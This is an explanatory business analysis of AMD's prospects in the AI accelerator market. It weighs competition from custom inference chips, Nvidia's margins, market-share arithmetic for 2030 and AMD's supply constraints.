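A company that serves a few models to huge numbers of people knows which calculations it needs, so it can design a chip for those and leave out the rest. Google's first TPU, which the company began using in 2015, could only do inference, and Google added training in the next version. Microsoft introduced its Maia 200 in January 2026 as an accelerator built for inference.

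Suppose designing a custom chip costs $500 million, and each one made saves $10,000 compared with buying a GPU that does the same work. The design pays for itself after 50,000 chips, roughly the number OpenAI needed to train GPT-4.5. The largest cloud companies buy far more chips than that, though a hospital never will. The growth in inference that Su describes makes it easier for these companies to justify designing their own chips.

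Four of the five companies she named already have an alternative of this kind. Microsoft and Meta design their own accelerators, and OpenAI is developing one with Broadcom. Anthropic rents both TPUs and Trainium, and has agreed to take up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, compared with up to 2 gigawatts from AMD. Investors also plan to lease Anthropic $63 billion of Broadcom chips, which is more than AMD's accelerator sales would total in three and a half years at the third-quarter rate.

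GPUs are still more flexible than custom chips. A custom chip takes years to develop, and developers may change how their models work in that time. Eastmoney reports that AMD's customers weigh deployment cost, flexibility and how soon they can get a system running. A customer might sensibly use custom chips for predictable inference and GPUs for training and newer models. That would leave AMD with less of the fastest-growing work.

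AMD can still sell the host CPU to a customer that chooses a custom accelerator. OpenAI picked AMD's EPYC "Turin" as the host CPU for its first custom accelerators (Kovar). But the server CPU market is much smaller than the accelerator market, so a CPU sale makes up for little of the lost accelerator sale.

### Faster answers

Specialist chips also threaten AMD, because memory speed limits how quickly a GPU can answer one user. AMD has turned to Cerebras for customers who want the fastest responses, and in the third quarter it announced plans to buy Taalas, a start-up that makes chips for low-latency inference.

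Taalas builds the parameters of one model into a chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory. The chip is very fast, but it can run only that model, with limited adjustments. A developer that replaces its best model every few months would need new chips each time. The approach is better suited to smaller models that a company expects to use unchanged for a year or more. AMD expects to complete its purchase of Taalas by the end of 2026 and plans to use the technology across its products.

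Nvidia had already made a similar move in December 2025, when it licensed technology from Groq, another maker of fast inference chips, and hired Groq's founder. The two deals suggest that neither company expects ordinary GPUs to be enough for every kind of inference.

Nvidia can also compete on price. It keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of its products, while AMD kept 56 cents across all its businesses in the third quarter. If Nvidia cut its prices by 30%, it would still keep 64 cents of each dollar. It has no reason to cut prices while chips are scarce, but it could afford to if buyers started choosing AMD for its cost per token.

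### Will GPUs keep most of the market?

Futurum Group reported in July that AMD expects GPUs to remain the vast majority of the accelerator market. GPUs clearly accounted for the vast majority of revenue in 2025. Nvidia's data center revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026 was about $194 billion, including networking equipment, while AMD put the whole accelerator market at about $200 billion in 2025. The two figures cover slightly different products and months, but custom chips can't have made up much of the total.

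The split in computing power is less one-sided. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Adding older GPUs probably takes the GPU share past half, but custom chips could still make up a large part of the rest.

GPUs make up a larger share of revenue than of computing because their prices include a large profit for the seller, while Google pays closer to cost for chips it designs itself. Suppose a GPU sells for $40,000 and a custom chip that does the same amount of computing costs its owner $15,000. If companies install equal numbers of each, GPUs account for half of the new computing and 73% of the spending. Su could therefore be right about spending even if custom chips do most of the inference.

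AMD's forecast for 2030 also depends on whether customers replace expensive GPUs with cheaper chips of their own. If they do, the dollar value of the accelerator market shrinks even though the amount of computing stays the same.

### What a point of market share is worth

In a $900 billion inference market, each percentage point of market share is worth $9 billion a year. That is more than half of AMD's current accelerator revenue, which is at most $17 billion a year from training and inference combined.

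| AMD's share of inference spending in 2030 | Revenue a year | Compared with all AMD accelerators now |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9 billion | about half |
| 6% | $54 billion | 3 times |
| 10% | $90 billion | 5 times |
| 20% | $180 billion | 11 times |

AMD could therefore triple its accelerator revenue by keeping its present market share, if the market grows as much as AMD says. In a $1 trillion accelerator market with the same 60% for inference, each percentage point of the inference market would be worth $6 billion.

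AMD's share of inference and training spending matters much more to it than the split between the two. Suppose it wins 10% of inference spending and 5% of training spending in a $1.5 trillion market. With inference at 60% of the market, AMD earns $120 billion. If inference rises to 70%, AMD earns $127.5 billion. If inference instead stays at 60% and AMD wins one more point of inference spending, it earns $129 billion.

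Custom chips could easily cancel out the benefit. If GPUs account for 80% of the $900 billion in inference spending and AMD gets 15% of that, its revenue is $108 billion. If GPUs account for only half, the same 15% share brings in $67.5 billion. So growth in inference favors AMD as long as most of it runs on chips bought from GPU makers.

### How much can AMD supply?

AMD can't yet supply as much as its customers want. Eastmoney lists wafers, substrates (the bases that connect chips to the rest of the machine), HBM and advanced packaging as limits on AMD's growth. Su visited Taiwan in October to meet suppliers, including TSMC, which manufactures AMD's most advanced chips. She said afterward that AMD would increase supply substantially in the coming year (Wheatley).

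The preparations are using up cash. AMD's inventory reached $11.5 billion in the third quarter, and its free cash flow, the money left after running the business and investing in equipment, fell by almost two-thirds. Analysts had partly expected this. By August they had cut their estimates of free cash flow for the quarter by 47% and more than doubled their capital spending estimates, according to S&P Global.

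Memory is a particular difficulty for AMD because its GPUs compete by offering more of it. The memory in a million MI455Xs would be enough for 1.5 million smaller MI450Xs, which may be one reason AMD is introducing that chip. When HBM gets more expensive, AMD also pays more per GPU for the memory that gives it its main advantage in inference.

AMD also gains customers because Nvidia's GPUs are scarce. A company that can't get enough of them may buy AMD's even if it would rather not, just as some have gone back to renting old H100s. AMD's sales in 2026 and 2027 may therefore be higher than they would be if buyers could choose freely. But customers that adapt their software to AMD's hardware out of necessity will find it easier to buy from AMD again.

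Customers also need sites and power for the racks. When the analyst asked whether they would have the money and land for 3 gigawatts in 2027, Su said AMD had planned the sites and power with them and knew which data centers the GPUs were going to. A customer with a fixed supply of electricity will care about tokens per kilowatt at least as much as tokens per dollar. AMD's measured lead over Vera Rubin is in tokens per GPU, so that customer can't use it to decide which rack to buy.
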